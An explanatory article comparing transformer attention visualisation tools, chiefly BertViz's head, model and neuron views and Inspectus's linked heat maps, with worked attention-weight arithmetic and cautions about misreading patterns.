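# How BertViz, Inspectus and other attention visualisation tools for transformer language models compare

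## What attention weights are and how to read a picture of them

Attention visualisation tools show how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, combines information from different parts of a text. BertViz, described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), draws lines between words. Inspectus draws heat maps. Other tools summarise long texts, follow one component of the model across many texts, or connect attention with the words the model produces. Most of these pictures are based on the same numbers, the attention weights.

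A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words treated as single units. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's vector first takes in information from other tokens' vectors through attention, and then a feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, which is largely why people want to look at it.

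The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They gave each layer eight heads, reasoning that a single head would have to average over everything worth attending to.

### From scores to weights

For each token, a head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It sets the attention weights by comparing the query of the token gathering information with the keys of the tokens it could gather from. The values carry the information that the head moves.

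The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides each dot product by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a query, and then applies a function called the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Written out for a single pair of tokens, the formula that Vig gives for a row of weights is

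$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $N$ is the number of tokens that token $i$ can draw on. Hold $i$ fixed, let $j$ run from 1 to $N$, and the result is one row of weights.

In this example, the text is "cats chase mice" and each word is one token. Queries and keys have 64 entries, as in the original transformer, and the query of "mice" has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of "cats", "chase" and "mice". Dividing these by 8, the square root of 64, gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then computes its result for "mice"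 by adding 0.67 times the value vector of "cats", 0.24 times that of "chase" and 0.09 times that of "mice".

Without the scaling, the scores would be 16, 8 and 0, and "cats" would take more than 0.999 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added it because they suspected that dot products grow with the number of dimensions in the vectors and push the softmax into a range where training signals almost vanish.

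Since the weights in a row have a fixed total, each one also depends on the other tokens' scores. Adding another token with a score of 2 to the front of the sentence lowers the weight on "cats" from 0.67 to 0.40, even if the score for "cats" stays the same. A weight of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable in a row of ten tokens but large in a row of a thousand.

A model that generates text from left to right has to predict each token without access to the ones that follow. It enforces this with a causal mask, a rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement the rule by setting the score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax, whose exponential is zero. If "chase" happens to have equal scores for "cats" and for itself, the full matrix for the example looks like this:

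| Attending token | cats | chase | mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| chase | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| mice | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

This matrix is the head's attention pattern on this text. Each row shows how one token's attention is divided among the tokens in the columns, so every row sums to 1, though columns need not. The first row's only nonzero weight is always 1, whatever the scores, because the first token can attend only to itself.

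### The array a tool receives

Many tools take their weights from Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. *Model outputs*, a page of the library's documentation, describes the layout as a tuple with one array per layer. Each array has four dimensions: the text within the batch, the head, the attending token and the attended token. Python counts from zero, so `attentions[4][0, 11, 9, 8]` is the weight that the tenth token of the first text gives to the ninth, in the head that researchers would call layer 4, head 11. The library takes the weights after the softmax, so they should sum to 1 over the last dimension. Checking this sum is a quick way to confirm that rows and columns are the right way round.

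The library returns attention weights only if the user asks for them. The faster "fused" implementations of attention never store the weight matrix, so a tool usually needs the plain "eager" one. The layout of the output also changes when the model generates text instead of reading a finished text. In the Hugging Face forum thread *What is the dimensionality of output_attentions?*, a GPT-2 user had expected one array per layer but received a tuple of tuples.

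The number of patterns grows quickly with the size of the model. GPT-2 small, an early text generator from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads, produces 144 patterns for every text, and BERT-Large produces 384. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) collected 720 patterns per run from the smallest of three StarCoder2 models, which complete program code, and 1,920 from the largest. Reading that many matrices one by one is impractical, so a tool needs a way to select or condense them.

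### Encoders, decoders and models with both

The possible attention patterns depend on the type of model. BERT is an encoder-only model that reads a finished text, and each token can attend to the whole text. In the formula, $N$ is then the length of the text, and any entry in the matrix can be nonzero. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model that generates text under a causal mask, so $N$ equals $i$ and every entry above the main diagonal is zero.

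The original transformer was an encoder-decoder model for translation. Its encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) remark in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that many modern language models have dropped this structure. Models such as BART, which people use for summarisation and other tasks, still use it.

An encoder-decoder model has two kinds of attention. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. In cross-attention, the queries come from the text the decoder is writing, while the keys and values come from the encoder's output. A cross-attention matrix has a row for each output token and a column for each input token, so it is usually not square. It needs no causal mask because the whole input is already available. The Transformers library returns encoder, decoder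 and cross-attention weights separately. BertViz also accepts them separately, with one list of tokens for the encoder and one for the decoder, and its page on PyPI, the Python package index, describes a menu for switching between the three.

### Weights, masks and attributions

A picture of attention invites two mix-ups, one with the mask and one with attribution.

A mask fixes in advance which tokens a given token can draw on, and the head computes its weights within those limits. The upper triangle in a picture of GPT-2 is empty for any text because of the causal mask. Padding is masked too. When a program processes texts of unequal length together, it fills up the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which the model has to ignore. Hugging Face's *BART* documents the input that marks them, an array of ones and zeros called `attention_mask`. Despite its name, it contains no attention weights,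 and a plot of it would show only where the padding is. Some models also restrict attention for speed. Longformer, a model for long documents, combines attention within a local window with global attention for selected tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Longformer*. Blank areas far from the diagonal in a picture of Longformer come from this design and aren't evidence that the distant text was irrelevant.

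An attribution is an estimate of how much an input, or a component of the model, contributed to a particular output. An attention weight belongs to one head in one layer, and the model does much more computation between that weight and the output. Elhage and colleagues write the result of a head for token $i$ as $r_i = \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$, the sum of the value vectors $v_j$ weighted by the attention pattern $A$. The head then multiplies this result by an output matrix and adds it to the token's vector, which later layers use. They stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes and how it writes that information to the token's vector. The pattern $A$ shows only where the head takes information from, so a token with a large weight but a very small value vector adds very little to the result.

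After the first layer, the vector at the position of "cats" may also hold information about other tokens, added by earlier heads. A dark cell in the "cats" column at layer 20 therefore means that the head drew on whatever information had accumulated at that position by then.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, by two properties. The head must attend to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one, and its output must raise the model's score for that same token as the next word. An attention pattern shows the first property, but checking the second requires measuring the head's output.

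### Four common patterns

A matrix picture puts attending tokens in rows from top to bottom and attended tokens in columns from left to right, and a stronger colour stands for a larger weight. A line picture of the kind that BertViz draws prints the text twice, as two vertical lists, and connects the attending token on the left with the attended token on the right; thicker or more saturated lines stand for larger weights. A token that attends to itself gives a cell on the main diagonal in the matrix and a horizontal line in the other picture. For a decoder-only model, four patterns that come up often look as follows:

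| Pattern | As a matrix | As lines |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | A stripe directly below the main diagonal | Parallel lines, each rising by one token from left to right |
| Induction | On repeated text, a stripe parallel to the diagonal but further from it, in the rows of the repeat | A bundle of steep parallel lines from the repeat up to the first copy |
| First-token sink | A strong first column | Lines from all tokens that meet at the top right and form a triangle |
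| Evenly dispersed | A filled lower triangle that gets paler towards the bottom | A fan of faint lines from each token |

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small is a clear example of the previous-token pattern. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much each head's weights change from sentence to sentence on a scale from 0 to 1. This head scored 0.004, so its weights depend on position and hardly at all on content. Yet it also matched grammar better than any other head in the model, with 42% of its attention connecting words in a grammatical dependency, such as a verb and its object. This happened because neighbouring words in their corpus are related this way 42% of the time. Anyone who saw this head on one well-chosen sentence could easily mistake it for a grammar detector.

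Olsson and colleagues illustrate the induction pattern with "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat". If a whole block of ten tokens repeats, the twelfth token attends to the third, the thirteenth to the fourth and so on, which gives a stripe nine cells to the left of the diagonal. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which a picture of the induction head alone does not show. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common at the start, so the previous-token head must first copy the identity of "cat" into the position of "sat".

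The stripe appears only when text repeats, so an ordinary sentence may not reveal that a head is an induction head. Researchers therefore use repeated sequences of random tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scores each head by the average attention weight from a token to whatever followed its earlier copy, over five random sequences. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. Such a score is a safer basis for labelling a head than the look of a diagonal. Katzy and colleagues, for instance, describe one recurring shape as resembling an induction head when its strongest weights are on the few preceding tokens, but a head that simply attends to nearby text would also fit that description.

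The first-token attention sink, in which the first token receives much attention regardless of its meaning, is the pattern that newcomers are most likely to see and misread. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. Newer models behave similarly. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. One proposed reason is that each row of weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to the head, and under a causal mask the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to.

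The strength of the sink varies between heads. *Surgery* (2026) shows a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Which tokens act as sinks also varies between models. In BERT and its relatives, they are the markers that open a text or separate two sentences. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that in the translation model NLLB-200 they are language tags and punctuation, wherever these appear. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learnable sink, an extra parameter meant to absorb surplus attention. The parameter replaced the first token as the main sink in some heads but not in others, and the developers left it out of their final design.

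The survey reserves the term "sink" for tokens that carry little information, so a strong column under a name or a rare word may well reflect the content of the text instead. Sinks also make any picture harder to read, because a few very large weights take up most of the colour scale and everything else looks pale. Katzy and colleagues put their patterns on a logarithmic scale for a related reason. Without it, the model they trained to reconstruct attention patterns got the hidden parts wrong. A logarithmic scale keeps the order of the weights and makes the small ones visible, but it also makes the small ones look more important than they are.

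In an evenly dispersed pattern, each token gives about the same weight to every token it can attend to. The tenth row has weights of about 0.1 and the hundredth about 0.01, so the picture fades towards the bottom. Faint lines are hard to compare by eye. Vig describes one GPT-2 head as spreading its attention roughly evenly over the previous words, except the first, but his more detailed view of the same head's calculation shows the weights declining with distance.

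Real heads often mix these patterns. Katzy and colleagues found a pattern in StarCoder2 with both a strong diagonal and vertical lines, which they take as a hint that a single head can have several behaviours. They also found square blocks of various sizes that they had not seen described before. When they fed the models random tokens instead of program code, few recognisable shapes remained and the squares disappeared. The picture therefore depends on the text as well as the head.

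## BertViz and its three views

BertViz grew out of a viewer that Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, wrote in 2017 for Tensor2Tensor, a software library for machine translation and related tasks. Other tools of the time drew attention as a heat map or as lines between two columns of words. Jones used lines and overlaid the patterns of several heads, because a transformer has several heads in each layer. He designed the viewer for the original encoder-decoder transformer, whereas BERT (2018) kept only the encoder and GPT-2 (2019) only the decoder.

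Jesse Vig, then at the Palo Alto Research Center, created the BertViz repository in December 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig describes how he extended Jones's viewer. He adapted its line drawing, now the head view, to BERT and GPT-2 and added two more views. The model view shows all layers and heads at once, and the neuron view shows how the attention weights are calculated. He presented a revised paper at the ACL conference in Florence in July 2019, and BertViz's documentation lists that version as the one to cite.

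In the revised paper, Vig planned to combine the three views in one interface, show value vectors, and let users edit attention weights or individual neurons. The current documentation still lists a separate function for each view and describes neither value vectors nor editing.

### Releases and upkeep

As of October 2026, PyPI's *BertViz* page lists version 1.4.1 as the latest of six releases.

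| Version | Released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 20 February 2021 | First of the six releases |
| 1.1.0 | 8 May 2021 | Support for encoder-decoder models |
| 1.2.0 | 31 July 2021 | Option to display only some layers or heads; repairs to the model and neuron views |
| 1.3.0 | 5 February 2022 | Axis labels in the model view; colours that stay the same when the user filters layers |
| 1.4.0 | 2 April 2022 | Saving a view as an HTML file; several neuron views in one notebook |
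| 1.4.1 | Probably 1 June 2025 | No published list of changes |

The dates for versions up to 1.4.0 come from the *bertviz* page on piwheels, a collection of Python packages for the Raspberry Pi. The descriptions of the changes come from Safety CLI, a security service for Python software. The date of 1.4.1 is less certain. DepScope's health report on *bertviz* dates the last update to 1 June 2025, which is probably when Vig uploaded the release.

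Version 1.4.1 seems to have brought maintenance work and no new features. If so, the last new feature was the HTML export of April 2022. Ecosyste.ms has a copy of the documentation from May 2025, just before the release, and it describes the same views, options and limits as the current PyPI page.

Work on BertViz continues, but sporadically. As of April 2025, nobody had changed the code since August 2023. RepoPi's *BertViz* page, which tracks GitHub activity, dates the latest change it recorded to 8 January 2026. An April 2026 copy of SourcePulse's *bertviz* page is consistent with that date and lists no new problem reports or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. People still download the package about 3,100 times a week, according to DepScope. The tool is much the same as the one Vig described in 2019, with more ways to filter and save the pictures.

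### The head view

BertViz runs in a Jupyter notebook or its online equivalent, Google Colab. The user loads a model with `output_attentions=True`, runs it on a text, and passes the attention weights and tokens to `head_view` or `model_view`, which displays the visualisation below the code.

The head view shows one layer at a time, drawing lines between the two copies of the text. A menu at the top selects the layer, and a row of coloured squares switches individual heads on and off. Each line has the colour of its head. When only one head is on, the view contains the same information as that head's matrix. Lines from different heads overlap, as in Jones's viewer. Showing heads together is useful for comparing two or three, but the view soon becomes crowded.

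Selecting a token leaves only that token's lines visible, and BertViz shades the tokens at the other end according to their weight. For an attending token, this shows a single row of the attention pattern. Vig demonstrates it on "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", in a GPT-2 head whose lines fan out over all the preceding words. Selecting "lazy" shows how that token divides its attention. In January 2024, a user asked in a GitHub issue for a way to pin the picture to one token, which suggests that the selection does not stay in place by itself.

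The user can also filter the lines when BERT reads two sentences together. If the user specifies where the second sentence starts, a menu can limit the display to lines from the first sentence to the second, for example. The user can also choose which layer and heads BertViz shows when the picture opens. To save a picture, the user sets `html_action='return'` and writes the result to an HTML file, which opens in a web browser. The model and neuron views have the same option.

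Vig found GPT-2 heads in which the lines connect the items of a list, the letters of an acronym with the words they stand for, or verbs with one another. He reports similar patterns in these heads for other inputs but does not say how many he tried. Vig and Belinkov searched more systematically, ranking 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each head by the largest single attention weight. For head 10 in layer 10, the top-ranked sentences they print all contain an acronym that attends to the phrase it abbreviates. They add that most heads captured several types of pattern, so a label such as "acronym head" may cover only part of what a head does.

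Vig illustrates the head view with an example of gender bias in GPT-2 small. He gave the model the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same text ending in "He". The model continued each prompt by always choosing the highest-scoring token. After "She", it generated a reply to the question, which implies that "She" is the nurse. After "He", it generated text in which he asked her whether she had ever had a heart attack, which implies that "He" is the doctor.

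Vig then looked for a head whose lines resemble coreference resolution, which means working out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. In the head he found, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". Vig concluded that how the model resolves pronouns may encode gender bias, and that this head may be a source of that bias.

The two prompts differ only in the pronoun, so the pronoun must cause the difference in attention. However, Vig shows only one pair of occupations in one order, and he does not swap them to see whether "She" still attends to "nurse" when the nurse asks the question. The picture also does not show that this head led the model to write what it wrote. In the first paper, Vig went further and inferred that the model is "heavily influenced" by the gender it associates with words, but he left that sentence out of the ACL version. He also suggested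 finding the neurons that encode gender in this head and changing them to control the bias, but he did not try it. Researchers later tested the gender finding causally by intervening in the model.

### The model view

A user who doesn't yet know which head to look at can start with the model view. It shows all heads in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each cell contains a small version of the head's line drawing without the tokens. Clicking on a cell enlarges the drawing and adds the tokens.

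At this size only the overall shape of a pattern is visible. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov saw several heads in the lowest layer with the horizontal stripes of tokens that attend to themselves, and others with the triangle of a first-token sink. They also saw some heads in deeper layers with only a few sharp lines, which suggests that these heads pick out specific relationships between words. These are often the most interesting heads to open, and finding them by checking heads one at a time in the head view would take far longer.

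However, the grid gets large quickly. Even for GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov's figure leaves out half of the layers and half of the heads, so it shows 36 of 144 patterns. Vig's figure for BERT shows 24 of 144. Users can also choose which layers and heads to show with `include_layers` and `include_heads`. The background is dark by default but can be set to light.

In the ACL paper, Vig uses the model view to find heads that link two sentences in BERT. His example is paraphrase detection, in which a model decides whether two texts have the same meaning. Knowing which words the model finds similar or different across the sentences may help with this task, so heads that link them are of particular interest. Vig gave BERT "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". In the grid, the heads that link these sentences look cross-hatched, because lines run from the upper half of the left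 column to the lower half of the right column, and from the lower left to the upper right. One such head is head 0 in layer 3. The user can enlarge it, or open it in the head view and keep only the lines from the first sentence to the second.

This method finds heads without going through all 144 by hand, but Vig leaves open whether those heads matter for detecting paraphrases. His pictures come from the general pretrained version of BERT, and he reports no test in which a model judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. A head may connect "mat" with "rug" because both words end their sentences, or because both follow "the", rather than because they have similar meanings. Comparing two sentences with the same structure cannot show which explanation is right.

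The first paper had a different use case for the model view. Vig noticed the first-token sink in many GPT-2 heads and called it a null pattern. He suggested giving the model a dedicated null position to receive this attention. He was not sure that this would improve performance, but it would make the model easier to interpret by separating attention that concerns the first word from attention that goes there by default. The learnable sink that MiniMax's developers tested years later is a similar idea.

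### The neuron view

The head and model views show which tokens attend to which, but not why an attention weight is large. Vig built the neuron view to show this. A "neuron" here is a single entry of a query or key vector. In GPT-2 small and BERT-base, each head's query and key vectors have 64 entries each.

The user chooses a layer and a head and then selects a token. From left to right, the view displays:

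- the query vector of the selected token;
- the key vector of every token it can attend to;
- the element-wise product, which is the result of multiplying each entry of the query by the same entry of the key;
- their sum, the dot product;
- the attention weight after the softmax.

Positive numbers are blue, negative numbers are orange, and stronger colours mean larger values.

The element-wise product column does not appear in the other views. For example, a head might have four entries per vector instead of 64. The selected token has the query (2, −1, 0, 1) and can attend to two tokens, A with the key (2, −2, 5, 0) and B with the key (1, 1, 5, 3).

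| Token | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Dot product | Scaled score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.73 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.27 |

The largest number in both keys is the 5 in the third entry, but it adds nothing to either score because the query has a 0 there. In the second entry, the query and the key of A are both negative, so two orange cells produce a blue one. A scores higher overall because of the first two entries, although the fourth adds more to B's score. The weights of 0.73 and 0.27 alone would not show any of this.

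The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If an entry added 10 to every token's dot product, the attention weights would not change. In the neuron view, it therefore makes sense to look for entries whose products vary from token to token. An entry that is bright blue for every token may look important without affecting how the head divides its attention.

Vig's use case for this view is the GPT-2 head with the fan of lines, head 10 in layer 1. Its attention declines steadily with distance from the selected token, except at the first token, which acts as a sink. He compares the pattern to a context window (a limited stretch of recent text) that fades out instead of ending at a fixed point.

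The query vectors of all tokens except the first are nearly the same, which Vig takes as a sign that the weights depend very little on what the text says. A small number of entries, which he marks with blue arrows, seem to produce most of the decline in attention with distance. The element-wise product in these entries decreases as the distance grows, so the cells turn from strong blue to pale blue or from pale orange to dark orange.

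Identical queries alone do not show that the head ignores content, because the keys could still differ from word to word. The marked entries help because their products change with distance, which means that the keys carry information about position. Still, this evidence comes from one sentence, and a word with an unusual key could break the pattern in another. The variability score that Vig and Belinkov computed over many sentences is a safer test of whether a head ignores content.

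Vig points out that people could use such a finding to change how quickly attention declines with distance, by altering the marked neurons or the weights that produce them. He imagines a slow decline for a scientific text, where distant context matters, and a faster one for a children's story. He did not test this, so it is unclear whether changing a few entries in one of GPT-2's 144 heads would noticeably affect the text the model writes.

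Vig and Belinkov apply the neuron view to head 6 in layer 8, which responds to content and attends to the items of a list. They use arrows to mark several entries that raise the weights of list items and one that helps direct attention to the first token, and note that the arrows are not part of the visualisation. BertViz does not rank neurons or search for the important ones, so the user has to pick them out by eye from rows of 64 coloured cells.

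### No controlled evaluation

All three use cases are demonstrations by the tool's developer, and none of the 2019 papers contains a controlled evaluation of BertViz. Vig did not measure whether people find relevant heads faster or more accurately with it than with a heat map, or how often meaningful-looking patterns turned out to be misleading. The corpus analysis in his paper with Belinkov measures how attention in GPT-2 relates to grammar and distance. It does not test how well people understand the model from the visualisations.

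There is also no test of whether the highlighted heads and neurons affect the output. In the first paper, Vig listed an empirical study of how attention affects predictions as future work, and in the ACL paper he noted that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions. The PyPI documentation contains a similar warning and refers users who want to know how the input influences a prediction to saliency methods, which estimate each input token's effect on the output. It lists the Language Interpretability Toolkit and Ecco as tools that provide these methods.

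The use cases show what kind of question a user can raise with each view: whether a pronoun head is biased, which heads compare two sentences, and which entries make attention fade. BertViz has no functions for the further experiments needed to answer these questions.

### Which models each view accepts

The head and model views need only the attention weights and the list of tokens, so they work with any standard transformer if the attention weights are in the layout used by the Transformers library. Most models in that library can supply them directly, including users' own fine-tuned models. Users of other software can rearrange their attention weights into this layout, and in some cases they can first load a model saved by TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, into Transformers. With current models, obtaining the attention weights is often harder than arranging them, since some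 attention implementations do not return them.

Version 1.1.0 brought back support for encoder-decoder models, the type for which Jones had designed his viewer. The documentation's example uses a translation model from the University of Helsinki's language technology group. The code gives the model the English sentence "She sees the small elephant." and a finished German translation, so the picture shows the model's attention as it processes the translation it was given. A user who wants to study the model's own translation has to generate it first and then pass it in.

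In an encoder-decoder model, the input and output usually differ in length, so each needs its own list of tokens. One user ran into an error and asked on GitHub how to visualise attention in this case. The documented method is to pass the encoder, decoder and cross-attention weights separately.

The neuron view is far more restricted. It works only with the special versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that come with BertViz, because it needs the query and key vectors, which the Transformers library does not return. Vig had to modify each model's code to return them, and he has done so only for these three.

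The attention weights are not enough to recover the queries and keys. In the example with tokens A and B, each dot product is the sum of four products, and infinitely many other sets of four numbers have the same sum. The softmax loses more information, because it keeps only the differences between scores. Many different queries and keys would therefore give the weights 0.73 and 0.27, so the original vectors have to come from inside the model.

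In March 2024 a user requested a neuron view for the LLaMA models. More than two years later, the documentation still lists the same three models for this view, all from 2018 or 2019. To trace attention back to queries and keys in a newer model, users have to adapt that model's code or use a different tool.

### Long texts and large models

According to its documentation on PyPI, BertViz is meant for shorter inputs and may run slowly if the text is very long or the model very large. In Colab, some visualisations can fail when the text is long because the notebook loses its connection to the machine that runs it. The documentation does not give a maximum number of tokens.

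Most of the difficulty comes from the size of the attention patterns. Each head has a weight for every pair of tokens, so a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many weights. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small produce 360,000 weights for 50 tokens and 36 million for 500. Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, produces 256 million for 500 tokens.

The recommended remedy is to display fewer layers with `include_layers`. This works well for a large model and a short text, but it helps less with a long text because each remaining pattern is as big as before. Restricting GPT-2 small to two layers cuts the weights for 500 tokens from 36 million to 6 million, which is still more than 16 times as many as all 12 layers produce for 50 tokens. In the model view, `include_heads` can reduce the number further, to 250,000 for a single head, but the user then sees only a small part of the model.

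Long inputs also make the views hard to read, however fast the computer is. In the head view, 500 tokens make two columns of 500 rows each, with up to 250,000 lines between them for a single head of BERT. The model view fits the same lines into a thumbnail.

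## Inspectus and its linked heat maps

Inspectus draws attention weights as heat maps and adds them up by token, layer and head. The machine-learning tool developer labml.ai first released it in May 2024. Varuna Jayasiri and Lakshith Nishshanke wrote it, according to the project's GitHub page. Like BertViz, it runs in a Jupyter notebook.

A single call opens four displays:

| Display | What it shows |
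|---|---|
| Attention matrix | The weight that each attending token gives to each attended token |
| Query-token heat map | For each attending token, the sum of its weights on the selected attended tokens |
| Key-token heat map | For each attended token, the sum of the weights it gets from the selected attending tokens |
| Heat map of layers and heads | The sum of the weights for each layer and head, normalised |

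In Inspectus, a "query token" is a token that attends to others, and a "key token" is one that is attended to. The names don't refer to the query and key vectors, which the tool never receives.

The displays are linked, so a selection in one changes the sums in another. Clicking a token selects only that token, and clicking it again reselects all of them. Shift-clicking a token adds it to the selection or removes it.

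The earlier pattern for "cats chase mice", with rows of (1, 0, 0), (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), is small enough to add up by hand. The totals for this one head are:

| Selection | Query totals (cats, chase, mice) | Key totals (cats, chase, mice) | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1, 1, 1 | 2.17, 0.74, 0.09 | 3 |
| "mice" as query | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1 |
| "cats" as key | 1, 0.50, 0.67 | 2.17, 0.74, 0.09 | 2.17 |
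| "mice" as query and "cats" as key | 1, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 |

The head totals are based on the assumption that the selection also applies to the heat map of layers and heads. labmlai doesn't mention this in its description, but if the selection didn't apply there, the map would be the same for every text and every model, for the reason given below.

### Why some totals are always equal

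If all key tokens are selected, each query token's total is the sum of a complete row of attention weights, which is always 1. With several heads, the total is the number of heads if Inspectus sums their weights and 1 if it averages them. Either way, the query-token heat map has the same colour everywhere and contains no information about the text.

The same is true of the head totals. An attention pattern for $N$ tokens has $N$ rows that each sum to 1, so every head has a total of $N$, whether it follows grammar or puts all its attention on the first token. If the user selects two query tokens, every head has a total of 2. The totals can differ between heads only when the user leaves out some of the key tokens.

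A second head might give 0.10 of the attention of "mice" to "cats", 0.80 to "chase" and 0.10 to "mice". Both heads have a total of 3 with all tokens selected, and a total of 1 with "mice" as the only query token. Once the user also selects "cats" as the only key token, the totals are 0.67 and 0.10, and the map shows which head connects the two words more strongly. Ranking heads for a pair of words in this way is probably the best use of the display.

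The colours show totals that labmlai describes as "normalized over the dimension", without giving a formula. If Inspectus divides each total by the sum for both heads, the shares are 0.87 and 0.13. Two heads with weights of 0.067 and 0.010 would give the same shares, although neither pays much attention to "cats". Dividing by the largest total would have the same problem. The map is therefore suitable for comparing heads under one selection, but the user has to check the matrix to see whether the strongest head's weights are large.

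labmlai's *Source code for inspectus*, from version 0.1.5, contains no normalisation in the main attention function. The function calls a helper to read the array, compares the size of each matrix with the lists of tokens, and passes everything on to the drawing code. It does not check that the rows sum to 1. A user who needs to know exactly how the colours come about can pass in a small array with known numbers, for example one in which every weight of the second head is twice that of the first, and see whether the two heads get different colours.

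The equal totals also help check the input. If the query totals differ while all tokens are selected, either the array does not contain ordinary attention weights or its rows and columns are swapped.

### Why early tokens get larger totals

Key totals vary when everything is selected, because columns need not sum to 1. In a model with a causal mask, however, much of the variation comes from position, because a token can receive attention only from itself and the tokens after it.

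The effect is easiest to see in a head with no preferences at all. If each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the pattern is:

| Attending token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Key total** | **2.08** | **1.08** | **0.58** | **0.25** |

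The first token gets more than eight times as much as the last, although no token is preferred. In general, row $i$ gives $1/i$ to each token it can reach, and token $j$ collects this from row $j$ onwards:

$$T_j = \sum_{i=j}^{N} \frac{1}{i}$$

Here $T_j$ is the key total of token $j$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. With 100 tokens, the total is 5.19 for the first token, 0.71 for the fiftieth and 0.01 for the last. A user who reads the key-token heat map as a ranking of important words would conclude that the text becomes less important towards the end.

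One correction is to divide each token's total by the number of tokens that can attend to it. In the four-token example, this gives 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, which still slopes downwards. Early tokens have higher totals both because they appear in more rows and because those extra rows are shorter, with larger weights. Dividing by $T_j$ instead removes the whole effect, because $T_j$ is the total that even attention would produce.

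For "cats chase mice", even attention would give totals of 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The actual totals are 2.17, 0.74 and 0.09, so the ratios of actual to even attention are 1.18, 0.89 and 0.27. "Cats" gets about three times as much attention as "chase" in the actual totals, but its ratio is only a third higher. Inspectus has no option for this correction, so the user has to calculate it from the array.

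A simpler remedy within the tool is to select one query token. The key totals then come from a single row, so the totals for the tokens available to that query can be compared fairly. If only the last of the four tokens is selected, every key total is 0.25. An encoder such as BERT doesn't have this problem, because without a causal mask, evenly spread attention gives every token a total of 1.

An attention sink at the first token makes the slope even steeper. MIT CSAIL's *Attention Spectrometer*, which shows how strongly each head attends to a document when the user asks a question about it, excludes the first position and all punctuation before adding up the weights. This removes the most common sinks, but the key totals above would still fall from 1.08 to 0.58 to 0.25 across the remaining three tokens.

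labmlai's own GPT-2 tutorial is likely to produce a picture of the position effect. The code creates the model from a configuration, which sets the size of GPT-2 but doesn't load its trained parameters. The model therefore starts with small random numbers, its attention scores are close together, and each token spreads its attention fairly evenly. The picture for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" shows how the tool works and reveals nothing about what GPT-2 has learned. To study the real model, the user has to load it with `from_pretrained("gpt2")` and use GPT-2's own tokenizer instead of the one in the tutorial, which is meant for program code.

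### What Inspectus accepts

The first argument of `inspectus.attention` is either the attention output of a Hugging Face model or an array from NumPy or PyTorch, two common Python libraries for numerical work. An array can have three layouts:

| Dimensions | Layout | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | attending tokens, attended tokens | One head |
| 3 | heads, attending tokens, attended tokens | One layer |
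| 4 | layers, heads, attending tokens, attended tokens | Several layers |

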